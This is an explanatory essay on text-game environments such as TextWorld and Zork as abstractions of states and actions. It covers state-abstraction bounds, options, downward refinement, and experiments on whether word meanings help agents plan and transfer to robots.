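# Language as an abstraction of states and actions for agents: planning without motor control, and whether it transfers to bodies

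## The claim that text removes the motor problem

A text environment is a simulated world in which every observation and action is a piece of text. AI researchers use these environments to study how agents plan, explore and pursue goals. Many descend from the text adventure games of the late 1970s and the 1980s. The usual example is Zork, which first ran on a mainframe in 1977. It opens with a short paragraph placing the player in a field west of a white house, near a small mailbox. When the player types "open mailbox", the game prints a line about a leaflet inside. When the player types "take leaflet", it prints "Taken."

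A robot with the same errand would have to find the mailbox in a camera image, reach for it, grip the door, pull with about the right force and pick up a sheet of paper without crumpling it. In Zork, a player does all of this with two typed phrases. In *TextWorld*, Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) used this feature of the games to argue for a research method. They wrote that language "abstracts away complex physical processes", so an agent can learn that opening a door gives access to the next room, and use that knowledge, without turning a knob in three-dimensional space. They thought this level of abstraction was useful for studying control and planning, both in isolation and together with language.

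A high-level command such as "open door" is a text action that stands for many movements. These movements are primitive actions, the smallest actions an environment accepts, such as one step forward or one joint movement. An embodied environment is a physical or simulated 3D world that the agent senses through cameras and changes by moving. If text commands remove only the need to control movement and keep what is hard about planning, researchers can study planning without waiting for better robot hands, and what an agent learns in text may later help it act in an embodied environment.

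### A text game as a decision process

The agent is whatever chooses the actions, here a computer program. On each turn it receives an observation, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A reward is a number that the environment returns after an action, such as a rise in the game's score. Reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by trial and error, so that the agent comes to favour actions that lead to more reward.

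Côté and colleagues describe a text game as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means the agent never sees the state itself. They define the process by seven elements, (S, T, A, Ω, O, R, γ).

| Element | Meaning | In the Zork exchange |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states, each a complete account of the world at one turn | The player is in the field, the mailbox is closed, the leaflet is inside it, and every other object has its place |
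| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the command | "Open mailbox" turns a closed mailbox into an open one |
| A | The words from which the agent builds commands | "open", "take", "mailbox", "leaflet" |
| Ω | The possible observations | Every text the game can print |
| O | The probability of each observation, given the state and the last command | After "open mailbox", the line about the leaflet |
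| R | The reward for an action in a state | Zero for both commands, because the leaflet is no treasure |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much a treasure many turns away counts now |

The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of γᵗrₜ over all turns t, where rₜ is the reward at turn t. With γ at 0.9, a point earned ten turns from now counts for about 0.35 of a point earned now. Côté and colleagues estimate that most text games give a reward roughly once every 10 to 20 steps even along the best route, so the agent has to choose many actions in a row for the sake of rewards it has not yet seen.

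Even without arms or cameras, an agent has to look for information and remember it. Before the agent opens the mailbox, the leaflet inside is part of the state but doesn't appear in any observation. The same text can also follow different events. "Taken" may be the response to picking up a blue key or a red apple, and an agent that later finds a locked blue chest needs to remember which one it picked up.

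When the TextWorld paper appeared, researchers mainly trained text-game agents with reinforcement learning inside the game. They now commonly use language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model can therefore read a transcript of the game so far and write a plausible command. A vision-language model also takes images as input. Unlike an agent that only types, a vision-language-action model (VLA) trains on robot data and turns images and an instruction into robot movements.

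### How TextWorld builds a game

Games like Zork present all their difficulties at once. Côté and colleagues ran three simple baseline programs on 50 hand-written games, for 1,000 steps per game, and none of them won a single game. To find out what was going wrong, they wrote software that can generate simpler games, down to a single room with two objects, one of which is edible.

At its centre is a logic engine. A state is a collection of facts, such as at(fridge, kitchen) and in(apple, fridge), and rules fix which facts an action uses up and which it produces. The rule for opening a container is:

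open(C) :: $at(P, R) ⊗ $at(C, R) ⊗ closed(C) ⊸ open(C)

P stands for the player, R for a room and C for a container. The symbol ⊗ joins facts that must all hold, ⊸ separates what the action requires from what it yields, and the dollar sign marks facts that remain true afterwards. If the player and a closed container are in the same room, the action replaces the fact that the container is closed with the fact that it is open. The motor problem disappears because whoever wrote the rule left out the hinge, the handle, the reach and the force.

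Older games get the same effect in a different way. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2020) describes how human-written games store the world as a tree of objects, where a location's contents are its branches and the player is an object like any other. The command "take leaflet" moves the leaflet from the mailbox's branch to the player's.

TextWorld's generator lays out a map of rooms by a random walk, scatters objects through it and searches the rules for a quest, which is a chain of actions where each action depends on something the previous one produced. The search can run forward from a starting state or backward from a goal. If the goal is to eat an apple, the backward search first puts the player in a kitchen with the apple in their inventory, since eating requires holding. It then creates a fridge and moves the apple into it, since the player must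 have taken the apple from somewhere, and finally closes the fridge. The game starts from that last state, and the solution is to open the fridge, take the apple and eat it. Every generated game can be won because the generator builds it around a solution in this way.

A grammar, essentially a set of sentence templates with interchangeable words, turns the facts into prose. The same container can be called a chest in one game and a cabinet in the next. A key shares its adjective with whatever it opens, as a hint to the player.

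In TextWorld, researchers can set the number of rooms and objects, the length of the quest and the size of the vocabulary. They can replace free typing with a menu of valid commands, so the agent doesn't have to learn how to phrase a command the game accepts. They can add a small reward whenever the agent moves closer to winning and a penalty whenever it moves away. They can also adjust observability, for example by having the game state that the chest is locked and has a red apple inside, which leaves nothing to explore. One TextWorld benchmark, Treasure Hunter, adapts other researchers' 3D maze task, in which the agent must find one object and avoid another. Its 30 levels range from five rooms without doors to twenty rooms with locked doors and locked containers, and none of them involves walking or seeing.

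### Why researchers chose text

The first argument for text was practical. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (Jansen, 2021) points out that robots are expensive to build and that experiments with them are slow and hard to scale. Simulated 3D worlds run much faster than real ones, but each new object needs a 3D model, and each new kind of action, such as using a saw or producing a gas, may need work on the physics engine. As a result, 3D simulators tend to offer few actions. ALFRED, a set of household tasks in a 3D simulator, has seven commands for handling objects and five for moving. Text worlds look poorer than 3D ones but give the agent more to do. Zork recognises 56 command verbs, and games of its kind have between 150 and 300 usable command patterns of the form "put something in something".

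Researchers also valued text for the control it gave them over the level of detail. *SCIENCEWORLD* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a text environment in which agents carry out primary-school science experiments, with simulated heat, electrical circuits and plant growth. It contrasts the single action "go to kitchen" with a sequence in which the agent puts a hand on the doorknob, turns it clockwise, pulls the door, lets go and walks through. An experimenter studying whether an agent can work out how to test a fork for electrical conductivity has good reason to prefer the single action.

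Speed is now a weaker argument for text games. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 122 text games for testing language models, uses a rewritten version of TextWorld's games that runs about a thousand times faster than the original. The paper also notes that when language models play, generating their text usually takes the most time. A faster simulator therefore helps a small network that needs millions of practice turns much more than a large model that spends a minute generating text before each command.

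### Isolation, retention and transfer

Writers on text environments often treat three claims as one. The first is that text lets researchers study planning and exploration apart from movement (isolation). The second is that the planning problem left in text is the same one an agent with a body faces (retention). The third is that policies learned in text work in bodies (transfer).

The claim that text isolates other problems from motor control has the firmest support. *Situated Language Learning via Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2021) recommends text games because they pose situated problems without the complications of motor control and vision, and test scores support this. On Microsoft's results page for TALES, OpenAI's o3 scores 100% on the TextWorld games and about 16% on the human-written ones. The 100-step cap explains part of the gap, since only 57% of the points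 in the human-written games can be earned within it. Motor control explains none of the gap, because neither set of games requires any. The scores have dated quickly. Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, last updated in April 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-pro nearly finished Zork in a single run with the help of the manual, a map and a written guide.

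Isolation also has a newer use. *TextQuests* (2025) is a benchmark made from 25 classic games by Infocom, Zork's publisher. It responds to demonstrations in which models played Pokémon with pathfinding tools and external notepads, which made it hard to tell how much of the play was the model's own.

However, text has an interface of its own. ALFWorld pairs a text version of ALFRED's household tasks with the 3D original. It returns the same error message, "Nothing happens", whether a command is misworded or the action is impossible. Cui and colleagues note that images compensated for this in the original design. An agent that has only the text may fail because it cannot find out what went wrong, rather than because it planned badly.

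Retention is harder to establish, though Zork offers some support. The player must enter an unlit cellar where a monster, the grue, eats anyone without a light. As Ammanabrolu and Riedl explain, a player who arrives without the lantern can neither go back for it nor get any further, and the game never rewards picking it up. The agent has to see many turns ahead that it will need the lantern, and an agent with a body would face the same difficulty. Text can also include bodily limits if somebody writes them down. Zork, for example, has a chimney that the player can climb only with a light load. In the Affine Layer tests, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had picked up the leaflet at the start, could not climb the chimney and never recovered. When the tester told it to drop the leaflet, it reached 98 of the 350 points.

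A text environment leaves out whatever its designers don't write down. *Knowledge-Gathering Agents in Adventure Games*, Hlubocky and Amir's early attempt at an agent that keeps track of such a world, repeats a list of typical features that Amir and Doyle drew up in 2002: actions are discrete, their effects are local and immediate, and there is no uncertainty in acting or sensing. In the first version of TextWorld, every action had a fixed result and nothing changed unless the player acted, so no door could lock itself after a few turns. Wang and colleagues chose science topics that did not depend on fine spatial reasoning, and their agent can boil water on a campfire without any risk of burning itself. They believe that planning in language is "simpler and more interpretable". It may be simpler because text removes irrelevant detail, or because it also removes part of the problem, and we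 cannot tell which from a score earned in the text environment.

Ammanabrolu and Riedl hope that text policies will adapt to agents that see, and they find the first ALFWorld results encouraging. Jansen makes a similar case for simulated 3D homes but, when comparing simulators, says that text offers only "limited transfer to real environments".

Isolation can hold while retention fails. Suppose a one-armed robot has to carry a mug of tea from the kitchen to a study whose door is shut. It must open the door before it picks up the mug, because afterwards its only hand is full. In a text version of the task, the player can carry any number of things and "open door" always works. Researchers can compare two planning methods in this game without motor control, so isolation holds. Retention fails because the plan "take mug, go to study door, open door, enter study" wins the game but would leave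 the robot outside the shut door with no free hand.

Adding one condition to the game's rule for doors, that the agent's hand must be empty, fixes this. The agent now has to open the door before it picks up the mug, so for this errand the planning problem is the same in the game as in the house. Transfer can still fail. The agent has learned to respond to sentences such as "the study door is closed", but the robot has a camera, and its software has to turn the images into sentences. If the software reports a slightly open door as open, the agent gets the mug first and then can't get through the door because its hand is full. If the mug slips, the agent is in a situation that no sentence in its training described.

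Transfer can also succeed when the text game leaves out part of the planning problem. An agent trained on the easier game may have learned that mugs are usually in cupboards, which would save a robot time in a real kitchen even though the agent never learned to plan around having its hands full. A good result on a robot is therefore weak evidence that the text game posed the right planning problem.

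## What an abstraction must preserve for a plan to work

A text environment can't record everything about a kitchen, and a planner doesn't need it to. The colour of the study door makes no difference to a robot carrying tea, but it matters whether the robot has a free hand. Research on state abstraction gives exact conditions under which a planner can safely ignore a detail.

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each detailed state of the world to an abstract state. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the function merges s₁ and s₂, and an agent that sees only abstract states has to act the same way in both.

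Suppose an agent must follow the instruction "heat the potato in the pot" without taking the potato out. In the text version, any object fits into any container, so six commands are enough: "go to counter", "open microwave", "take pot", "put pot in microwave", "close microwave" and "turn on microwave". In a real kitchen, the pot may be too large for the microwave, in which case the agent has to use the stove.

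The problem arises after the third command, when the agent is holding the pot in front of the open microwave. The best next action is to put the pot in if it is small and to go to the stove if it is large. The text doesn't mention the pot's size, so φ merges two states that need different actions.

Merging states is often harmless. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) gives the example of Upworld, a grid ten rows high and four columns wide where the agent earns a reward at the top. Moving up is always best, whatever the column, so a φ that keeps only the row reduces 40 states to 10 without reducing the agent's reward. The pot's colour is irrelevant in the same way, but its size matters to the plan.

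### What merged states can have in common

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts abstractions into five types by what they preserve. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the kind of process described in the previous section, but with nothing hidden from the agent. Most of the types depend on Q-values. The optimal Q-value of an action in a state, Q*(s, a), is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then chooses the best actions afterward. Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that estimates these values from experience.

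| φ merges two states only if they agree on | Does planning with the abstract states give an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards of every action and its chances of leading to each abstract state | Yes | Yes |
| The Q-values of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The optimal Q-values of every action | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle |
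| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

To work out the best action from the abstract states, an agent needs to know what each state is worth. This explains the last row, which is surprising because an agent that already knows the best action in every state needs nothing else. Suppose an agent in a hallway can carry a potato to either of two kitchens. "Heat potato" is the best action in both, but it earns a reward of 1 in the first and only 0.1 in the second, where the microwave barely works. If φ merges the kitchens and weights them equally, both appear to be worth 0.55, so the agent will go to whichever is nearer, even if that is the bad one.

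An abstraction can also preserve too much, which makes it larger than planning requires. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, describes a small grid world with two extra variables, a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. The agent can change either variable anywhere, but it incurs a penalty and never benefits. The full problem has on the order of d² states. Because the penalty for changing the colour rises with the colour's value, an abstraction that preserves every optimal Q-value has to keep the colour, and its size grows with d. If the abstraction preserves only the best action and its value, it can drop both variables, and its size doesn't depend on d. When the abstraction preserved the best action alone, it also dropped one of the agent's two coordinates, and planning then produced a worse policy.

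The text version of the potato task doesn't meet even the weakest of the five conditions, because the small pot and the large pot have different best actions.

### How much an approximate abstraction can lose

Two real situations are hardly ever exactly alike, so exact conditions rarely allow much merging. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman therefore let φ merge states that are merely similar. In the main case, the optimal Q-values of any two merged states differ by at most ε for every action. The agent finds the best policy for the abstract states and follows it in the detailed world. Compared with the best possible policy, it loses at most

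2ε / (1 − γ)²

from any starting state, where γ is the discount factor.

The proof first bounds the error in an abstract state's Q-values, which are averages over the states it merges. Each average can be off by up to ε, and the errors add up over future turns to at most ε/(1 − γ). When the agent compares two actions, it may overrate one and underrate the other by that much, so it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) on one choice. It may make such a choice on every turn, so its discounted losses can add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

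With γ = 0.95, as in the paper's experiments, the bound is 800ε. Rewards in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so no policy's value can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 20, and the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.025. At ε = 0.01, it allows a loss of 8. In a task with a single reward of 1, the Q-values of merged states must be within 0.000125 of each other for the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1.

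A second version of the bound applies when merged states have similar rewards and similar chances of leading to each abstract state. Designers can check this condition without solving the task, but the guarantee is much weaker. The bound is 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of detailed states. With 100 states and γ at 0.95, it is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.000013.

The potato task shows where the loss comes from. Let the agent earn 1 when the potato is hot.

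- If the pot is small, two more commands follow "put pot in microwave", so the Q-value of that command is 0.95² ≈ 0.90.
- The stove takes five commands (go to it, put the pot on it, turn it on, wait, wait again), so going there is worth 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 with either pot.
- If the pot is large, "put pot in microwave" wastes one turn and the agent can still go to the stove afterwards. The Q-value is 0.95 × 0.81 ≈ 0.77.

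The merged states differ by about 0.13 in the value of the microwave command. The bound then allows a loss of about 103, which is useless when no policy can be worth more than 20. In the text version, the microwave is worth 0.90 and the stove 0.81, so the agent chooses the microwave. With a large pot, the attempt fails and the abstract state stays the same, so the agent repeats it forever. The actual loss is therefore 0.81, the full value of using the stove. A single failed attempt reduces the value by only 0.0407 compared with going straight to the stove, but this loss recurs on every turn, and the discounted total is 0.0407/(1 − 0.95), or 0.81.

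Giving the abstract model the right proportion of large pots doesn't help. If half of all pots are large, each microwave command in the averaged model has an independent 50% chance of working, although the outcome for a given pot is actually the same every time. Retrying until the command works therefore appears to have a value of 0.86, still higher than the stove's.

The bound describes the worst case, and measured losses are often much smaller. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman tested their method on Taxi, a grid task in which the agent picks up passengers and drives them to their destinations. At ε = 0.02 the bound allows a loss of 16, but the agent lost nothing. At a slightly higher ε, its performance collapsed because φ had merged states that the agent needed to tell apart to finish the job, and it earned a reward only for finishing. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states and many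 good policies, performance declined gradually as ε rose. Household tasks are more like Taxi, since they give a reward only at the end and one missing detail can prevent completion. The researchers also built each abstraction by first solving the full problem, so the experiments show that good abstractions exist but not how a designer would find one before solving the problem.

### A text command is an option with its policy hidden

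So far φ has simplified only the states, but text simplifies actions too. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) presents the standard theory of extended actions, which it calls options. An option consists of a set of states where the agent may start it, a policy to follow, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, the option open-the-door can start wherever there is a door, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it stops when the door is open.

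The text command "open door" also has a starting condition, since the game accepts it only in certain states, and an ending condition, since it ends when the game prints the result. It lacks a policy for getting from one to the other. In an embodied environment, a controller has to supply that policy by turning the high-level command into primitive actions.

Besides the policy, text hides how long a command takes. Suppose each of the six commands in the potato task stands for 25 primitive actions, 150 in total. With γ at 0.95 per step, a reward keeps 74% of its value from six steps away but less than 0.05% from 150. For the robot to weigh the future as the text agent does, its discount factor per movement has to be about 0.998. The bound 2ε/(1 − γ)² then becomes meaningless once ε reaches about 0.001, compared with 0.025 in the text version. Long actions therefore make the guarantee easier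 to use, provided the actions work.

The options also have to suit φ. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) studies φ-relative options, which start in one abstract state and stop as soon as the agent leaves it. If φ treats each room of a house as one abstract state, a φ-relative option is a way of leaving a room. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) refines the definition so that the option also depends on the abstract state the agent came from, such as the previous room.

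With φ-relative options, a plan over abstract states corresponds to exactly one policy in the detailed world, so researchers can calculate the plan's value. Without this restriction, an option could stop or continue anywhere, and an agent in a given detailed state might be partway through one option, partway through another, or about to choose a new one. The state would have a different value in each case.

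Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues proved that combining abstract states with options loses at most ε/(1 − γ) in value if every abstract state has at least one option whose value stays within ε of the best option's from every detailed state inside it. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, this bound is 0.2, compared with 8 under the earlier bound. The newer bound applies to the best policy that the options can express, while the older one applies to the policy that planning produces, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

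The researchers also tested this in a house of four rooms. With one well-chosen option per room, a learning algorithm found a near-optimal route after very little practice, but with random options it failed even after a million samples. Adding more good options slowed learning because the agent had more to choose from. The researchers had again made the good options by solving the problem first.

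The same paper proves that the loss can be small only if every detailed state has some nearly optimal option available. The potato task meets this condition, since the microwave command suits the small pot and the stove command suits the large one. It doesn't meet the condition that guarantees a small loss, because no single command is good for both pots. With a large pot, "put pot in microwave" never changes the abstract state, so as a φ-relative option it never stops. Sutton and colleagues allow options that stop after a set time, but such an option must track how long it has been running.

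It would also work to leave the text unchanged and give the agent a more capable option. The command "get the pot heating" could have an inner policy that checks whether the pot fits in the microwave, puts it there if it does, and otherwise carries it to the stove. That one option is then best for both pots, so φ needn't mention size. But the controller then does part of the planning, and researchers had turned to text to study planning without a controller.

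### How much searching six commands save

Shorter plans make the search for a plan much smaller. Suppose the text agent can choose among 20 commands on each turn. A computer can check all 20⁶, or 64 million, sequences of six commands. Now suppose a robot arm has six joints and can turn any one of them slightly in either direction, so it has 12 primitive actions. There are 12¹⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁶², sequences of 150 actions. No practical planner would list them all, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Even 150 actions is modest, since a robotics experiment described below allowed up to 2,048 low-level steps per object.

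The text agent's 64 million sequences leave out the movements, which a robot still has to find. If the robot can work out the 25 movements for each command separately, it searches six sets of 12²⁵ sequences, or about 6 × 10²⁷ in total. That is still too many to list, but far fewer than 10¹⁶². *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* shows more generally that, under suitable assumptions, planning in levels reduces the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

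One assumption is that the pieces don't interact, but in a kitchen they often do. If the robot picks up the pot by its long handle, the handle may stop the microwave door from closing, so the robot has to plan the grasp and the placing together. Planning two commands jointly means considering 12⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10⁵⁴, which removes most of the saving from splitting them up.

### When every abstract plan can become a real one

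*The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) gives a condition under which a planner never has to abandon an abstract plan it has chosen. An abstraction has the downward refinement property if, whenever the detailed problem has a solution, the planner can turn every valid abstract plan into a detailed plan that works by keeping the abstract steps in order and adding steps between them.

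They worked mainly with a kind of abstraction named after an early planning program, ABSTRIPS, which simplifies a problem by dropping some of the conditions that actions require. The text version of the potato task is one of these, since it leaves out the condition that the pot must fit in the microwave. With a large pot, it lacks the downward refinement property, because the task can be solved with the stove, but no sequence of movements carries out the valid text plan that uses the microwave.

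A weaker property still holds, the upward-solution property in Bacchus and Yang's *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, which means that every detailed solution has a corresponding abstract plan. Abstractions that only drop conditions always have this property, because a plan that meets all the conditions also meets any subset of them. The stove plan, for example, is also valid in the text, so a planner that tries another text plan whenever one fails will eventually reach it. Trying other plans would not help if the game's designer had left out the stove.

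How much a planner has to backtrack depends on how often its abstract plans fail. If it has ten text plans and only one works, it will try 4.5 bad ones on average before the good one. If four of the ten work, it will try 1.2. With several levels of abstraction, the extra work multiplies. Bacchus and Yang (1992), in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, gave each abstract plan a fixed probability of being workable at the next level down and calculated the expected amount of search. Abstraction helped greatly when the probability was very high or very low, but not necessarily in between. When most plans work, the planner seldom has to backtrack, and when almost none do, the bad ones fail at once. In between, the planner does a lot of work on bad plans because many of them fail only after several levels.

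The very low range has little practical use because it covers only probabilities below one divided by the number of ways to refine a plan, and that number is usually large. Bacchus and Yang's experiments with existing planners agreed with the model in the range that matters. Abstraction sped up the search only where most abstract plans were workable, and elsewhere it sometimes slowed the planner down. Bacchus and Yang also found that it is usually better for plans to fail at the upper levels than at the lower ones. In the potato task, the planner should therefore check the size of the pot before working out how to grip it.

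In this model, a failed plan wastes only computing time. Task and motion planning, which searches for commands and movements together, is also meant to find failures before the robot moves. If a robot instead discovers a failure by pushing a full pot against the microwave, it may spill the water.

If failure does no damage, trying and then replanning works well. Suppose half the pots are large and the agent remembers failed attempts, so it tries the microwave once and, if that fails, goes to the stove. With the earlier values, this policy is worth 0.84 on average. An agent that knew the size in advance would get 0.86, and the text agent that keeps trying the microwave would get 0.45. Most of the text agent's loss comes from not noticing that the first attempt failed.

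*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) extends downward refinement to worlds where actions can have several outcomes. Its labelling function, which maps the robot's observations to symbolic facts, serves as φ. The abstract solution is now a policy that covers the possible outcomes. For every policy that solves the abstract problem, there must be a low-level policy that solves the real one and whose every step either stays in the same abstract state or leads to one the abstract policy allows for.

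To meet this condition, the potato task could give "put pot in microwave" two outcomes: the pot goes in, or the agent learns that it is too large. The second outcome has to add that fact to the abstract state. Otherwise "keep trying" counts as a solution in the text, where each attempt has some chance of working, even though no robot can fit a pot that is too large into the microwave.

BISON, a system built by Chen and colleagues, learns such policies from demonstrations. It works backwards from the goal to find what had to be true before each action, then replaces particular objects with variables, which gives rules that apply to any number of objects. A small neural network learns the movements. They trained the system in eight simulated robot-arm environments on problems with three objects and tested it on problems with one to ten. It succeeded in 79% of the tests on average.

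In one environment, a factory task, objects could jump to new places at random, which the abstract model didn't include. Planners that planned only once, at the start, never succeeded. Two planners that replanned when they ran out of actions succeeded in 59% and 51% of the tests, and BISON succeeded in 62%. With movement left out, BISON's rules solved problems with 10,000 objects in under a minute. Planning was now easy, and according to the researchers, many of the remaining failures came from carrying out the movements.

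### Adding "fits", and what it costs

The most direct repair is to put the missing condition back. In the notation of TextWorld's rules, with O for the object and I for the player's inventory, the new rule is:

put(O, C) :: $at(P, R) ⊗ $at(C, R) ⊗ $open(C) ⊗ $fits(O, C) ⊗ in(O, I) ⊸ in(O, C)

The abstract state now records whether the pot fits the microwave, so φ distinguishes the small pot from the large one. For a large pot, the stove plan is valid and the microwave plan no longer is. With respect to size, the text again has the downward refinement property.

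A kitchen with 20 portable objects and 8 containers needs 160 new facts, one for whether each object fits in each container. These facts add little to the search for a plan, because pots don't change size. Most of the effort goes into finding out which facts are true. A game designer can write them down. On a robot, the state estimator, which turns camera images into the description a planner uses, has to infer them from the images, unless the system learns from experience which facts it needs and how to recognise them.

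One predicate may also not be enough. Whether the pot fits in the microwave depends on which way its handle points, whether its lid is on and whether a plate is already inside. Any of these can make a valid text plan fail, so each needs another condition in the rule. A designer who adds them all is gradually rebuilding the 3D simulator that the text was supposed to replace.

The planner also needs a way to handle unchecked facts. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for objects, facts and actions, usually treats any fact missing from the description as false. If a robot has never measured the pot, the fact that it fits in the microwave is missing, so the robot would never try the microwave. Chen and colleagues instead treat missing facts as unknown, which allows a policy that first checks whether the pot fits. Neither convention helps if the state estimator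 wrongly reports that a large pot fits.

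## Whether natural language adds anything to symbols

The theory in the previous section does not use words. An abstraction φ merges the same states whether a closed microwave is labeled closed(microwave) or 4071. If text environments are useful only because they have few states and few commands, a game written in numbers would be just as useful. If the words themselves help, they must connect the game to something the agent already knows about mugs and microwaves, and that knowledge might also hold in a real kitchen.

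Researchers have tested this by removing the meaning of the words and leaving the rest of the problem alone.

### Four uses of language

Papers about agents that "use language" can mean four different things by it.

| Use | Example with a mug | What the words do |
|---|---|---|
| Text as observation and action | The game prints that the microwave is closed, and the agent types "open microwave" | They are all the agent ever sees or produces |
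| Text as instruction | A person asks for a hot mug on the desk, and a robot works from its cameras and motors | They set the goal |
| Captions of images | Software finds a mug in a camera image and writes "you see a mug" | They replace the image, including any mistakes in it |
| Formal symbols printed as words | A program stores in(mug, microwave) | They tell one symbol from another, as any other unique string would |

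A robot that follows spoken instructions still has to see and move for itself, so it may not use a text abstraction. Its success is therefore little evidence for training agents in text games.

ALFWorld, the paired text and 3D household environment mentioned earlier, has all four. As Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, explain, the software stores each scene as a set of PDDL facts, for example:

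at(player, microwave) ⊗ in(mug, microwave) ⊗ closed(microwave) ⊗ openable(microwave)

ALFWorld uses TextWorld's engine, so rules update these facts and templates turn them into sentences, as in the games described earlier. The goals in the training games, such as putting a hot mug on a desk, also come from templates. In the 3D version, an object detector supplies the objects' names, and similar templates turn them into captions.

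A short program could turn most of these sentences back into facts. *NeSyPr* (2025) describes a version of ALFWorld that uses PDDL instead of English for both observations and actions. The English therefore contains no information about the kitchen that the facts lack, and anything it adds must come from what the reader already knows.

Shridhar and colleagues expected natural language to add a good deal to symbols. They hypothesised that agents working in language can draw on "semantic priors", for example that apples are usually in the kitchen, that a sink is good for washing them and a refrigerator isn't, and that it is better to wash an apple before slicing it. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) names guessing where household items are likely to be as a key challenge in ALFWorld, where a task can have more than 50 locations.

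Suppose a desk lamp is in one of 50 places. An agent that knows it only as object 17 has to search in an arbitrary order, and will look in 25.5 places on average. An agent that recognises the word "desklamp" can start with the desks, shelves and dressers. If there are five of these and the lamp is on one of them, the agent will look in three places on average. But if object 17 keeps its number from game to game, the first agent can learn from experience where it is usually found. The two agents may then perform equally well when tested in familiar games.

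### Replacing the text with random numbers

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, ran such a test on 12 human-written games from the Jericho collection, including Zork I and Zork III. Their agent learned Q-values, which are estimates of how much reward a command will lead to. One neural network converted the observation into a list of numbers, another did the same for a possible command, and a third combined the two to estimate the Q-value. On each turn, Jericho gave the agent a list of valid commands, and the agent favoured those with high estimates.

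The researchers compared four versions of this agent:

- The ordinary version received the full text of the game, with descriptions of the location and the player's possessions.
- A location-only version received just a phrase such as "Living Room" as its observation, although its commands stayed in words.
- In the hashed version, a hash function converted every observation and command into a number, which the software then used to generate a random vector. The same text always produced the same vector, but two texts that differed by one word produced unrelated ones.
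- The last version used words and had an extra task, called inverse dynamics. From the texts before and after a command, it had to work out what the command was and write it down. It also earned a bonus for reaching situations where it did this badly, which encouraged it to explore.

They trained each version separately on each game for 100,000 steps and repeated this three times. The scores below are fractions of the points available, averaged over the 12 games. The final score is the average over the last 100 playthroughs of training.

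| What the agent received | Final score | Highest score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Location name only | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Random hashes | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Words, with the extra task | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The hashed agent scored lower than the ordinary one only in Zork I, with 35.5 points against 39.4. Its higher average comes mostly from one game, Pentari, where it scored 51.9 out of 70 and the ordinary agent scored 26.5. The result is therefore weak evidence that hashes are better than words, but good evidence that the ordinary agent gained nothing from the words' meanings.

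It did need to tell situations apart. The location-only agent reached nearly the same high scores during training but couldn't do so reliably. In the previous section's terms, its φ merged states that need different actions. Zork's living room, for instance, has a trap door under the rug. A random number for each situation would distinguish the room before and after the player moves the rug as well as a paragraph of description would, but the phrase "Living Room" is the same in both cases.

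Yao and colleagues attribute the result mainly to memorisation. The agent was trained and tested in the same game, where the same command nearly always had the same effect, so it could learn which command led to a higher score after each number. The list of valid commands made this easier by keeping the choices few. It also revealed information, since an agent that sees "unlock box" can infer that there is a locked box. When the researchers varied the games' random events from one playthrough to the next, scores fell to about 0.17, but agents using words and agents using hashes still scored about the same.

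They then tested whether anything learned in Zork I would help in Zork III. They froze the networks that encoded the text and retrained only the part that estimates Q-values, for 10,000 steps. The agent that had done the extra task scored about 1 out of 7 points in Zork III, while the best agents trained on that game from scratch had reached about 0.4 after 100,000 steps. The hashed agent scored about 0.3. The ordinary word agent scored even lower, possibly because its text encoders had overfitted to the rewards in Zork I.

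Meaning helped here because the game was new and the extra task had forced the agent to keep track of the text's content. The gain was less than one point, though, and the two games are very similar. These agents also had no outside knowledge of English. Anything the encoder had learned about lanterns and doors came from Zork I, and it could be reused because the two games share vocabulary.

Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that did have outside knowledge. In their household games, the agent has to put objects where they belong. After training, each agent played some games with familiar words and some with new ones.

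| How the agent encoded text | Familiar words | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Random hashes | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Pretrained word vectors | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Albert, a small language model | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa, a larger language model | 0.70 | 0.53 |

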